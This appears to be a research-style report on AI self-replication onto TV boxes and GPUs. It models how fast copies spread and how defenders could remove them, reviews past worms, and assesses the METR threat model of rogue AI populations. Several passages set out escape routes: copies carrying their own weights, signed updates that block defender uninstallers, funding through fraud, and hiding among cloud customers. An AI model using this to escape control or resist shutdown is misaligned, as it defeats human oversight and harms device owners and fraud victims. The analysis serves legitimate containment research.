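Part of the gap may close without better models. Each new copy would normally have to solve the same problems again, so Zhou and Freeman had small models leave notes for later ones. Nolan reports that success at the set-up task was 45% in the first generation and reached 84% in later ones. The weights didn't change, but later copies could read what earlier ones had learned, which is a simple form of adaptation.

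The difference compounds over a chain of set-ups. The chance of five successes in a row is about 2% at a 45% success rate and about 42% at 84%. The average number of attempts per success also falls from 2.2 to 1.2, which saves a lot of time when a single step takes most of an hour.

The 84% figure is the best result among the later generations, so some of the rise could be luck. Notes should help most when the next device resembles the last one, and they could mislead a copy that lands on something different. But manufacturers make cheap off-brand TV boxes in large numbers, so a worm could find thousands of nearly identical ones. Someone deliberately launching a replicator could also write good notes in advance, giving even the first generation an advantage.

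### How fast it would spread

Zhou and Freeman's doubling time of days depends mainly on how long one copy takes to make another. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, estimates a day or more, which is plausible given the speed of the TV boxes. A model spread over 15 boxes has to take over 15 more to reproduce. If each new box took ten steps of 1,000 tokens, copying would take 150 steps, or about four and a half days. With steps of only 200 tokens, it would take about 21 hours. These step counts are guesses, but they show how much the doubling time depends on the agent's efficiency. A model that saved its commands and reused them on identical boxes could be faster than either figure. One that had to hunt for devices it could enter would be slower, and the network test didn't measure that delay because every device was open. Nobody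 can measure the doubling time of such a population until one exists, at least in a laboratory, so "days" is a projection.

Even a very large population of small models on household devices would have little computing power. Stanciuc compares such a population with Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes. An AI replicator on a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, Nvidia's high-end data-centre GPUs. Renting 40 H100s costs $100–160 an hour, at $2.50–4 each.

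So a criminal who wants computing power has little reason to build a replicator out of TV boxes. Still, two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model at once, each writing a word every three or four seconds. That's too slow for a fast-moving attack, but it might be enough to keep looking for new devices, which is all the population needs to survive.

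### Why there would be no central off switch

Household replicators would be dangerous because they would be hard to switch off. The largest commercial models, some of which Nolan estimates at more than 5 trillion parameters, have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor and stop them. The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop a copy running on a rented GPU server, but the company that owns the server can still turn it off. If the model runs on a stranger's television box, neither the developer nor a cloud company can shut it down.

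The owner could unplug or reset the box, but would first have to know that something was wrong, and most people would have little reason to check a TV box that still played films. The manufacturer might send out a security update, but Stanciuc notes that internet-connected devices have often shipped with weak security, and a company that sells a cheap box may not support it for long. Without an update, removing the replicator would depend on a very large number of owners, most of whom wouldn't know their boxes were infected.

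Conventional botnets often take orders from servers that the police can seize. A replicator that runs its own model on the device could make its own plans without those orders. If it downloads its weights from a public site, the site's operator could block the download, at least until the replicator found the same file elsewhere. A replicator that brings its weights with it to each new device wouldn't need the download.

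When a model is split across a group of 15 boxes, losing one box stops the whole group unless it has a spare. But there would be many groups, and stopping one would not affect the others, so no single action would shut down the whole population.

People could still act against a replicator that has no central off switch. The worm in the network experiment had an obvious one, the server running GLM-5.2. Even without such a server, the copies would have to send each other large files, and Stanciuc reports that internet providers could notice this traffic between devices that don't normally communicate. The warning about having no central off switch applies to a complete replicator that needs no outside model, which nobody in the study built.

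### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman extrapolated from the past improvement of small open-weight models and estimated that one would match GLM-5.2 around the end of 2026. According to The Dispute Index, they call this a rough estimate, and it assumes that small models keep improving at their historical rate. They say that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after", but give no date.

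The prediction about skill is the better supported of the two. In Palisade's tests, small models had already replicated onto prepared servers, and a single new version could raise the number of copies from none to a few. A model with about 30 billion parameters could plausibly spread across Anthropic's network of open devices soon, and the notes make this more likely.

Getting from there to a worm on real TV boxes would take longer than "soon after" suggests. A model with 30 billion parameters could meet the forecast, but its weights would take up about 15 GB at 4 bits each, so it would need at least four TV boxes just to hold them, and realistically more. It would also have to manage the spread at close to 0.39 tokens per second and get into devices whose owners or makers had closed the port. Matching GLM-5.2 would not guarantee any of this. Better compression, better small models or household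 devices with more memory could each shorten the wait, but the trend in the study measures only skill.

As of early December 2026, the forecast's deadline is a few weeks away. The clearest way to check the forecast would be to repeat the eight-device test with newer models of 30 billion parameters or fewer. A success would confirm the prediction about skill, but confirming the wider warning would require a small model that manages the spread while running on the devices themselves. Saxton's test came after the forecast but provides almost no evidence about it, because he used a much smaller and older model and asked it to control lights.

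### Testing Kurtzer's objection

According to Nolan, Gregory Kurtzer argues that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He objects that, in the network test, the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, and that the researchers told the programs to spread and "deliberately left" the targets without a login. He concludes that the team engineered the experiment to succeed and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim.

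He is right about hacking. The worm entered through a connection that required no password, so the test gives no evidence that a small model could break into a device with a working login. How much this matters depends on how many real devices are just as open. Kimwolf's two million infections suggest that human attackers can get into many TV boxes, and someone launching an AI worm could give it a method that already works. The objection is stronger for an agent acting alone, which would have to find its own way in.

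The complaint about agency is also accurate, but Zhou and Freeman claim that small models may soon be "capable enough" to replicate, not that they would try to. The instructions do count against news coverage that treated the result as evidence of AI going rogue.

Whether GLM-5.2 self-replicated depends on the definition. In a trial, it set up other models on more machines without human help, which counts in the broad sense. But it didn't copy itself, and the models it installed depended on its server for the next round. Kurtzer is correct by the stricter standard of a population that can continue by itself, and Zhou and Freeman agree that no full replicator exists. His point about launching deserves more attention than it got, because Palisade's agents succeeded less often when they had to launch their own successors. If the researchers' software launched the models at every step, the four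 successes in five trials overstate what GLM-5.2 could do alone.

The study's title is also open to criticism because it describes AI models that "may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter", which sounds like a claim about today's models, whereas according to the text, small models may be months away. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about open-weight models, although that doesn't make the measurements wrong.

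Other critics, including the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register, made points similar to Kurtzer's. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, read the study differently and called it a reminder to watch for capability thresholds, according to The Dispute Index. That reading is fair because the experiments identify the abilities to watch for, even though they are weak evidence that household replicators are about to appear. In a better experiment, researchers would put a small model on a set of real TV boxes behind a firewall, close the open port on some of them, and leave the model to manage everything from the boxes. If it failed, the step where it stopped would show what still holds such replicators back.

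## Can copies be removed faster than they spread?

Defenders can remove copies faster than they spread if the copies multiply slowly and the cleaned machines stay clean. Past worms usually spread too fast for this. Several infected most of the machines they could reach within a day, and the clean-up took months or years. An AI replicator that took days to double in number would be far slower, which would help defenders a great deal. But many of the methods that worked against earlier outbreaks depended on the malware using a central server or a fixed exploit (a ready-made way of using one particular security flaw), and an AI replicator might use neither.

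### The epidemic model

The standard way to describe an outbreak comes from the study of infectious disease:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − dI

The left side is the rate at which the number of infected machines, I, changes over time. N is the number of machines the replicator can infect. Each copy makes b new copies a day while nearly all of those machines are uninfected, and d is the daily rate at which copies are removed. (The d in dI/dt is only the notation for a rate of change.) The bracketed term is the share of vulnerable machines that the replicator hasn't reached, so the spread slows as targets run out.

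Early in an outbreak, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows at a rate of b − d. If b is below d, the average copy disappears before replacing itself, and the population dies out. If b is above d, the population grows exponentially and then levels off.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a version of this model without the removal term to the Code Red worm of 2001. Leaving out removal was reasonable at the time. Moore, Shannon and colleagues explain in *Internet Quarantine* that earlier work on computer viruses, which needed people to pass them on, had found a threshold below which even limited defences could stop an infection. Worms spread many orders of magnitude faster than those viruses, but clean-up was no faster, so the threshold stopped mattering in practice. It would matter again for a replicator that takes days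 to double.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a population of copies doubles every three days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's rough estimate of "days". Then b = ln 2 / 3 = 0.231 a day. To keep the population constant, defenders have to remove half of it in every doubling time, or about 21% of all copies each day (1 − e^−0.231 = 0.206).

The table shows what happens at other removal rates, assuming that N is so large that the replicator never runs short of targets.

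| Share of copies removed each day | What happens to 100 copies | What happens to 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million after about 40 days | Keeps growing |
| 10% | 1 million after about 73 days | Keeps growing |
| 20% | 1 million after about 3 years | Keeps growing |
| 25% | Down to one after about 81 days | Down to one after about 8 months |
| 50% | Down to one after about 10 days | Down to one after about 30 days |

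Removing 10% of copies a day delays the outbreak by 33 days but doesn't stop it. Near the threshold, a small change in the removal rate has a large effect. At 20% the population still grows, but takes years to become large, and at 25% it dies out.

Even if the replicator itself doesn't change, the longer defenders wait, the more machines they must find each day to remove the same percentage of copies. Removing 21% a day means finding 21 machines when there are 100 copies, but about 206,000 machines every day when there are a million, probably in dozens of countries.

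Removing nearly all the copies once, and then stopping, only delays the spread. Removing 99% of them sets this population back by 20 days, and removing 99.99% sets it back by 40. To eradicate the copies, defenders must keep removing them faster than they appear until none are left, while slowing the spread only requires them to keep removing some. Eradication also takes a different kind of effort, because the last few copies are likely to be on the machines that are hardest to find.

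The equation describes averages, but chance matters when there are few copies. If defenders remove 10% a day, a single copy and its descendants have a 46% chance of dying out by luck (d/b, with d = 0.105). With ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is less than one in 2,000. Chance can also make a worm spread faster than average. When Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red 100 times, after four hours it had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but about 80% in runs near the bad end of the range. They recommend designing defences for those worse runs.

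### Reinfection, patches and new attacks

If cleaned machines remain vulnerable, the replicator can infect them again. If defenders remove 10% of copies each day, the example population stops growing when 54% of N is infected (1 − d/b). If N is 2 million devices, about 1.09 million would stay infected, and defenders would be cleaning about 109,000 devices a day indefinitely.

Patching a machine takes it out of N, which lowers the ceiling on the population and can also slow the spread. A worm that picks internet addresses at random wastes more attempts when fewer machines are vulnerable, so b falls in proportion to N. In the example, patching 54% of the vulnerable machines would bring b down to d, so removing 10% a day would be enough to stop the growth.

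How much patching slows an AI replicator depends on how it spends its time. If it works for hours on each target before giving up, as the Toronto worm might on a network of mostly secure machines, each patched machine delays it considerably. If it can quickly tell which devices are vulnerable and spends most of its time installing the model, failed attempts take little time and patching barely slows it until targets run short. A replicator that starts with a list of vulnerable machines, like the "flash worms" Staniford and colleagues described in 2002, loses even less time.

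An attacker can in turn increase N by finding another way in. If a new attack doubles both N and b in the example, the infected share settles at 77% instead of 54%. The number of infected devices nearly triples, from 1.09 million to 3.09 million, even though defenders still remove 10% a day. Against a worm like the Toronto one, which builds attacks from published advisories, defenders would have to patch devices as fast as new advisories come out.

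The model has well-known weaknesses. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tried several epidemic models on six years of data about the Conficker worm and abandoned them. The basic versions assume constant rates, which may be acceptable over a few weeks but not over six years, and for some countries quite different rates fitted the data equally well. The equation is useful for estimating whether a change would speed up or slow down an outbreak, and roughly by how much, but it can't forecast an outbreak.

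### What ended past outbreaks

| Outbreak | What stopped the growth | What remained | What this relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | A stop date in the worm's own code | Mostly unpatched machines, which it infected again in August | The author's choice of date; later, a patch for one flaw |
| Slammer, 2003 | It ran out of vulnerable machines | At least 75,000 infected machines | One flaw and easily recognised traffic |
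| Conficker, 2008 | It ran out of vulnerable machines, around 2010 | Nearly a million infected machines after six years | A few fixed ways in; central addresses for its orders |
| Mirai, 2016 | Too few new targets, then a router patch and probably action by network operators | About 100,000 infected devices in February 2017 | Fixed passwords and exploits; central servers that installed it |
| Hajime, from 2016 | Ordinary turnover limited it, but no takedown ended it | Up to about 95,000 active devices in 2018 | No central server to seize |
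| WannaCry, 2017 | A "kill switch" web address | Variants that ignored the switch | A check in the worm's code |
| Emotet, 2021 | Police took over its servers and sent out an uninstaller | Its operators, who rebuilt it within ten months | Central servers |
| PlugX clean-up, 2025 | The FBI used the malware's own delete command | Infected computers outside the operation | A central server and a delete command |
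| BadBox 2.0, 2025 | Companies cut off servers that controlled it | Backdoors built into the devices | Central servers |

### Worms that outran human defenders

The Code Red worm attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports that it infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours on July 19, 2001. The number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes, so defenders would have had to clean half of them every 37 minutes to keep the total from growing. Microsoft had released a patch more than three weeks earlier. Even after wide news coverage of the outbreak, the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day in the last week of July.

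The worm stopped spreading because its author had programmed it to switch on the 20th of each month from infecting machines to attacking the White House website. Rebooting a machine cleared the worm from memory but didn't fix the flaw, and on July 19 some machines caught it while their owners were installing the patch. The worm began spreading again on August 1 and infected about 275,000 machines by midnight. Moore and colleagues attribute the drop from July mainly to patching, so the clean-up had reduced N, but not nearly enough to prevent a second outbreak. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after that outbreak.

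The first version of Code Red had barely spread. Every copy generated the same list of addresses to try, so new copies kept trying machines that older copies had already infected or failed to infect. The July 19 version differed only in giving each copy its own random list. A doubling time measured for one version of a replicator may therefore be a poor guide to the next, even if the two differ only in how copies divide up the search.

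Slammer, which struck in January 2003, was faster still. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same team, reports that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Many network operators were blocking its traffic within an hour. Conditions for blocking were ideal, because the traffic was easy to recognise and used a port that few people needed for anything important. The filters relieved congested networks but did not limit the infection, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could infect.

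The Slammer worm spread quickly because it fitted into one 404-byte packet and didn't need to wait for a reply. The 119-gigabyte model file in Palisade's tests is about 300 million times larger. A replicator that carries its own weights can't spread as fast as Slammer, and one that copies only its harness still has to wait for a model to work out each attack. So fast worms are a bad guide to how much time defenders would have against these systems.

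Worms may be a better guide to detection. Slammer was easy to notice because its copies flooded the network. Moore and colleagues point out that a worm could stop sending traffic once it had infected everything, and that if Slammer had stopped after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days. Many of the infected machines might never have been found. A slow replicator makes fewer attempts per hour, although moving large model files would be harder to hide.

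### How quickly defenders would have to react

*Internet Quarantine* simulated a Code Red-like worm with 360,000 vulnerable machines to find how soon defenders would have to act to keep infections to 1% after a day. The simulation tested two defences, assuming that every machine on the internet took part. Blocking the address of each infected machine worked if it happened within 20 minutes of that machine's infection. Blocking any traffic that contained the worm's recognisable pattern, or signature, allowed two hours, because a single signature covers every copy.

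The 20-minute figure comes from the epidemic model. It is roughly 1/b, the average time one infected machine needed to infect another. If defenders isolate each copy within that time, it leaves fewer than one successor on average and the outbreak shrinks. For the illustrative replicator, 1/b is 4.3 days.

Four days is enough time for people to respond if they know about the infection. If each copy stayed active for 10 days, the median detection time the Palisade team cited, it would leave about 2.3 successors before anyone isolated it, and the population would keep growing. Halving the detection time to five days would bring that number almost down to the threshold. So on company networks, earlier detection might help as much against a slow replicator as a better clean-up tool.

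The two-hour allowance for signatures assumes that the worm looks the same on every machine. The researchers note that if a worm varied so much that each infected machine needed its own signature, filtering would be no better than blocking addresses one by one. The Toronto worm comes close to this because it writes its attacks for each target. Defenders couldn't count on recognising the exploit, though they might still recognise something else the copies have in common.

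Containment is also harder when only some networks filter traffic. In the simulation, filtering by the 100 largest networks covered 99.7% of the routes between networks. However quickly those networks reacted, a worm that made 100 attempts a second, ten times as many as the simulated Code Red, still reached 18% of vulnerable machines through the few routes left open. Filtering at the edge of half of all customer networks involved more than 5,000 networks but worked much worse, because the large networks also carry other networks' traffic. These limits were found with very aggressive worms. A slow replicator would give partial defences more time to work, but copies could still survive on unprotected networks.

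### Kill switches, seized servers and delete commands

On May 12, 2017, a British security researcher stopped most of the WannaCry outbreak by registering a web address. He didn't know at first that this would happen, as he describes in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017). WannaCry tried to contact the address before doing anything else and shut itself down if it got an answer. In the model, registering the address cut b to almost zero for every copy that could reach it, without cleaning any machines.

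The success lasted only until people changed the code. Three days later, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version with a different address, which the company also registered. That address received about one connection per second. Other people removed the check entirely. Sophos, a security company, analysed 2,725 variants from late 2018 and found that all of them bypassed the kill switch. In three months, its products blocked 5.1 million attempts by infected computers to infect its customers' machines.

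The file-encrypting part of these later variants no longer worked. SME Channels reports Sophos's finding that they acted as an "accidental vaccine", because a computer that already had one was safe from further infection by the same malware, so they used up part of N. Relying on this effect with AI replicators would be reckless, since a copy that does no damage today might follow different instructions later.

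An AI replicator would have a kill switch only if its makers built one in. Guan and colleagues gave their laboratory worm features that limit its spread, but a criminal could leave such features out. A switch in the code is also less dependable when the agent can edit that code, as the laboratory worm sometimes did.

Police have also removed malware by taking over the servers that control it. Emotet was a botnet that spread mainly through email attachments and sold other criminals access to the machines it infected. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its servers and used its update system to send out a version that uninstalled itself that April. One command was enough to remove the copies that received it. But the arrests and seizures didn't reach all of Emotet's operators, and people still opened attachments, so N was as large as before. By November 2021 the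 operators were rebuilding the botnet using another one, TrickBot. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of malware distribution networks, reports that such takedowns have had mixed success and that few researchers had examined how operators respond.

Courts have allowed similar clean-ups without the owners' involvement. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a version of PlugX, a spying program that spread through USB drives, from about 4,200 American computers and networks. The French company Sekoia had gained control of the server that the infected machines contacted, and PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Deletion alone doesn't prevent another attack. In April 2021, the FBI removed hackers' backdoors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers but did not patch the flaws that had let the hackers in, so someone else could have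 used the same flaws the next day.

An AI replicator may have no equivalent of these commands if each copy runs its own model, because it needs no control server and its makers have no reason to include remote deletion. But copies that accept instructions from each other might also accept forged instructions from defenders, unless they check for a digital signature.

### The machines that nobody cleans

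The Conficker worm is the best evidence of what happens after defenders win control. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. By January 2009, a third of machines still lacked the patch. A new version could infect more machines because it also spread through USB drives and weak passwords.

Computers infected with the Conficker worm checked 250 formula-generated web addresses a day for new instructions. Microsoft, internet registries and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group (2010) to block those addresses before the attackers could use them. The group had to block every address because the attackers needed only one to send instructions. Two small errors in March 2009 let the attackers update part of the botnet. The new version generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. The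 group still mostly cut off the attackers, who eventually abandoned the botnet.

Conficker kept spreading after its operators lost control of it, since each copy could find and infect machines without instructions. In most countries the number of infected machines peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the blocking began. Asghari and colleagues conclude that the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. Six years after the group took over its addresses, nearly a million machines were still infected.

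In the median country, the infected population fell by 37% a year, or about 0.13% a day. This is the net decline, so owners were cleaning or replacing machines faster than that while some machines were reinfected. The decline was still far below the 21% a day needed to keep the number of copies of the example replicator constant. People seemed to clean up infections even more slowly than they replaced computers running Windows XP.

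Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers clean them. Asghari and colleagues compared countries with and without such centres and found no detectable difference in how fast Conficker declined. One possible reason is that providers gave Conficker low priority because nobody was controlling it. They would probably take an active AI replicator more seriously, so its copies might be removed faster than Conficker was. But the machines left infected were not harmless, since about 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker data.

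WannaCry also remained on machines after its outbreak. Six months later, Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) counted about 900 million attacks that the kill switch had prevented. Later, PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage* reported that almost 640,000 internet addresses had contacted the switch in one week. If the switch went offline, machines that depended on it could become dangerous again.

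Counts of infected machines based on internet addresses can be badly wrong. Providers often give the same machine a new address, which makes the count too high. During two weeks in August 2001, researchers saw 2 million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten minutes. When many machines share one address, the count is too low. If copies are being removed about as fast as they spread, a difference of a few percentage points decides whether the population grows or shrinks, but the available counts may be off by a factor of ten.

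### Household devices

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, is the closest precedent for a replicator on household devices. It infected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying common factory-set passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) reports that it doubled about every 75 minutes at first, reached 64,500 devices in 20 hours, and then levelled off at 200,000–300,000.

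In the model, infections plateau when cleaned machines stay vulnerable. Mirai was stored only in memory, so restarting a camera removed it, but the password stayed the same and the next scan could infect the camera again. In late November, an operator added an exploit for a different kind of router, and the number of infected devices briefly reached 600,000. It fell again after the German provider Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers.

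By the end of February 2017, only about 100,000 devices were infected. Much of the decline happened in a few networks. Telefónica Colombia had once had the most infected devices of any network, but its number fell by 98.5%, which suggests to Antonakakis and colleagues that some operators took action. This is the most encouraging case in the record, because removal outpaced spread even though most owners did not know anything was wrong with their devices. An internet provider can also act against an AI replicator on its customers' devices, whatever exploit it used to get in.

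Mirai relied on central servers, which an AI replicator might not need. An infected device found new victims and reported them to a central server, and a separate server then logged in and installed the malware. Shutting down those servers would have stopped that botnet from growing. But someone published Mirai's source code in September 2016, and researchers later identified 33 separate groups of control servers. Taking down one group left the others running. The same could happen if someone published a harness for an AI worm.

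Hajime targeted many of the same devices but had no central server. Its copies found updates through the public network that BitTorrent users rely on to share files. The list of updates was digitally signed, so defenders couldn't pass off an uninstaller as an update. In *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, Herwig, Harvey and colleagues found up to about 95,000 active devices. A new exploit in March 2018 almost immediately doubled the botnet's size.

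Half of Hajime's infections lasted less than about five hours, mostly, it seems, because people restarted their devices. If copies disappeared at a steady rate, about 96% would be lost each day. Hajime survived because it reinfected devices faster than it lost them. The illustrative AI replicator spreads too slowly to do the same. At that rate of loss, its average copy would last about seven hours and leave 0.07 successors, so the population would collapse within days even if no defender acted. To survive on household devices, a slow replicator would have to save itself to storage and start again after a restart, which Mirai and Hajime did not have to do.

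BadBox 2.0 shows how hard it can be to remove malware from a device. It is a botnet of cheap Android devices, many of them TV boxes, that often came with a backdoor already installed. The security company HUMAN counted more than a million infected devices in March 2025, when it worked with Google and others to disrupt the botnet's servers. In a lawsuit that July, Google put the number at more than 10 million. Cutting off the servers stops the operators from using the devices, but a backdoor in the built-in software can survive a factory reset, and many of the makers provide no update to remove it.

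BadBox 2.0 is more useful for estimating the removal rate d than the spread rate b, because it grew through shops and app downloads rather than from box to box. If an AI replicator got into the built-in software of such boxes and nobody blocked them from the network, copies would disappear only as households threw the boxes away. If households replaced their boxes every five years, d would be about 0.05% a day.

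## Could an established population of AI copies be shut down?

Defenders could probably shrink an established population of AI copies a great deal, but they could never be sure they had removed every copy. Anyone with a public model could also start the spread again. How many copies survived would depend mostly on whether they could buy or steal enough computing power without being detected, which no replication experiment has tested against real defenders. Even if a population survived, it might do only limited harm.

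### METR's argument

Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR made the best-known case that a shutdown might fail in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). It goes roughly like this:

1. A capable model gets out of its developer's control because the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or the model escapes. Some copies end up running with no human in charge.
2. The copies earn or steal money and use it to get computing power.
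3. They spend the surplus on more copies, so the population grows.
4. They spread across many small, hidden clusters of computers. Finding one cluster doesn't lead the authorities to the others, so shutting them all down becomes impractical.

METR found no decisive barrier to a population of AI agents that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. It considered business email compromise as a source of income. In this fraud, someone poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to pay into the wrong account. If AI agents took 5% of that market, they would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could buy gaming GPUs, which METR estimated make up about 10% of the computing power available for inference. The experts METR consulted thought that agents who competently used known anonymity methods could probably hide most of their clusters.

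The lower end of that range fits the income estimate. A data-centre GPU costs $1–2 an hour to rent, so $100 million a year would keep between 5,700 and 11,400 of them running. A million GPUs would cost $9–18 billion a year, far more than 5% of one type of fraud could pay for. One GPU can serve several agents at once, so a million agents would need fewer than a million GPUs, but a population of millions would still need other large sources of income.

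"No decisive barrier" is also a weaker claim than "likely to happen". The argument assumes agents that can work competently for months at crime, purchasing and concealment. The experiments of 2026 support some of its premises much better than others:

| Premise | Evidence by late 2026 | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model is out of its developer's control | Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, replicated in a third of its runs at Palisade | Whether a public model can manage its own affairs for months |
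| Copies can get computing power | Agents took over machines in the Palisade and Toronto tests | Taking over defended machines, or renting and buying hardware |
| Copies can support themselves | The agents in these tests had no bills to pay | Whether income would exceed costs |
| The population grows | Chains of up to seven generations in the Toronto test | Growth over months on real networks |
| Hidden clusters survive a search | Nobody in these tests was looking for the copies | Almost everything |

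The best-supported premises are the ones that sceptics doubted in 2024. In *AI Replication*, a sceptical essay on the economics of replication, Rohlf (2024) judged replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. He wrote that a model could get what it needed by hacking in real time, which no model could then do well enough, or by earning money by itself. The Toronto worm has since shown a good deal of the hacking ability, at least on a network without defenders, but whether a model could earn the money is still an open question.

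### Can a copy pay its own way?

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Segerie (2024) argues that the economics depend on whether an AI agent can keep earning as much as its GPU costs, say $1 an hour, without help. If it can earn more, it can save up for a second copy, and then both can save. Segerie expects the number of copies to grow exponentially at first and then probably level off, leaving something like an endemic virus.

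The calculation must also include the cost of setting up a copy and the time before someone shuts it down. Suppose a copy earns $2.50 an hour, pays $1.50 an hour in rent, and setting up another copy costs $100. It can set up another after 100 hours, so the population doubles about every four days. If it earns only $1.60 an hour, saving $100 takes about six weeks. If it earns less than $1.50 an hour, it runs out of money and the cloud company cuts it off.

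If cloud companies closed these accounts after three days on average, most copies in the first case would disappear before they could afford a successor, and the population would shrink. The companies would only need to notice stolen cards or false identities quickly enough, even if they didn't know the customer was an AI. The threshold is the same as in the epidemic model, with the surplus divided by the set-up cost replacing the infection rate.

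Segerie's plateau follows from competition. Copies of one model have the same skills and look for the same jobs, so each new copy tends to lower what the others can earn. They also compete with legitimate businesses, which can rent the same GPU, run the same open-weight model and sell the same work. Those businesses can sign contracts and open bank accounts, and they don't lose their equipment when someone investigates. If competition pushes the price of a task down towards the cost of running the model, an agent in hiding will probably lose money on it because it has extra costs.

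Rohlf is more optimistic about honest work than this suggests. He lists freelance writing, software development and bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws), and thinks such work would probably bring in more than enough to keep an agent running and replicating, though not enough to train new models. A $20,000 bounty would rent one GPU for about a year and a half at $1.50 an hour. But once many people can run capable bug-finding agents, those agents will quickly claim the easy bounties. This competition makes a large population living on honest work unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a self-supporting one, because a few lucky copies might earn enough to support many others.

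Some of the work also requires more reliability than agents have had. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* reports that agents still get stuck, repeat the same steps while running up costs, and need human help to recover. According to the essay, this is likely to change as models improve and running costs fall, but lower costs help an agent only if its earnings don't fall just as fast.

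People can profit from self-replicating agents before the agents can survive on their own. An owner can open accounts, fix what breaks and keep the profit, and has a strong reason to start more copies while the business makes money. So the first large populations will probably have owners. The police could arrest an owner, but an owner also gives the agents a legal identity and wants to keep them running. If the owner later disappears or loses control, the agents will already have customers and accounts.

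### Crime and stolen machines

AI copies could earn much more from crime than from freelance writing. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, which looks high, but even a tenth of that would pay for 38 GPUs for a year. He also cites estimates that North Korea stole $600 million to $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022, so a group can keep stealing on a very large scale while many governments pursue it. But North Korea's hackers have a state's protection, which AI copies would lack unless a government or criminal group chose to shelter them.

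Rohlf expects crime to attract police and security researchers, but points out that the prospect of arrest may not deter an AI agent. That would weaken one of law enforcement's main tools, but police could still freeze the agent's money, seize its servers and warn its victims. Frauds also leave complaints and payments to trace, so a population that grows by stealing gives investigators more evidence as it grows.

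An AI agent that steals computing power doesn't need a bank account or have to pay rent, and the victim pays for the electricity. But machines that are both exposed and powerful enough are still scarce. The owner of an expensive GPU is also likely to notice when it slows down, and human criminals want the same machines for mining cryptocurrency. Cheap household devices are easier to take and keep, but even millions of them provide little computing power.

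In its 2025 RepliBench tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for example through a cloud provider's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. The later Palisade results suggest that the strongest models have largely overcome the difficulty with copying. The Palisade tests provide little evidence about whether models can keep their access, because nobody tried to remove the copies.

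### Strong copies are harder to hide

A population in hiding has to choose between many weak copies and a few strong ones. The weights of a commercial model with 5 trillion parameters would need 2,500 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 GB, so one copy would need at least 32 of them, which would cost $80–128 an hour. Running them outside a data centre would require about 22 kilowatts for the chips alone, roughly the average electricity use of 18 American homes.

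A thief with stolen weights could meet those requirements for a few copies. Running thousands of copies would take tens of thousands of high-end GPUs, and few companies sell or rent out so many. The hidden clusters METR describes are more plausible with smaller models. Air and colleagues note that Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are both small enough to run on a high-end gaming PC, and they expect containment to become much harder as replication reaches cheaper hardware. Millions of people own such PCs, so buying one raises no suspicion.

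An agent that rents its hardware can also hide among ordinary customers. Air and colleagues point out that transferring large models and running inference servers are routine in the AI industry. A cloud company that closed every account doing these things would lose many of its best customers, so it would have to look for other signs, such as who is paying.

Even if investigators found all the copies, they might have no authority to remove them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, describes a self-sustaining population that nobody can shut down because no single party has power over all the machines. The organisation that first deployed the agents may believe it has switched them off, while surviving copies keep acting in ways that others can trace back to it. The obstacle is partly legal and political. Although a cloud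 company can close an account in minutes, a police force can't order the shutdown of a server in another country.

### Mistakes over long tasks

To survive for months, a population has to handle a long series of unfamiliar problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this requirement with METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. GPT-5 succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, whereas autonomous replication was thought to require weeks.

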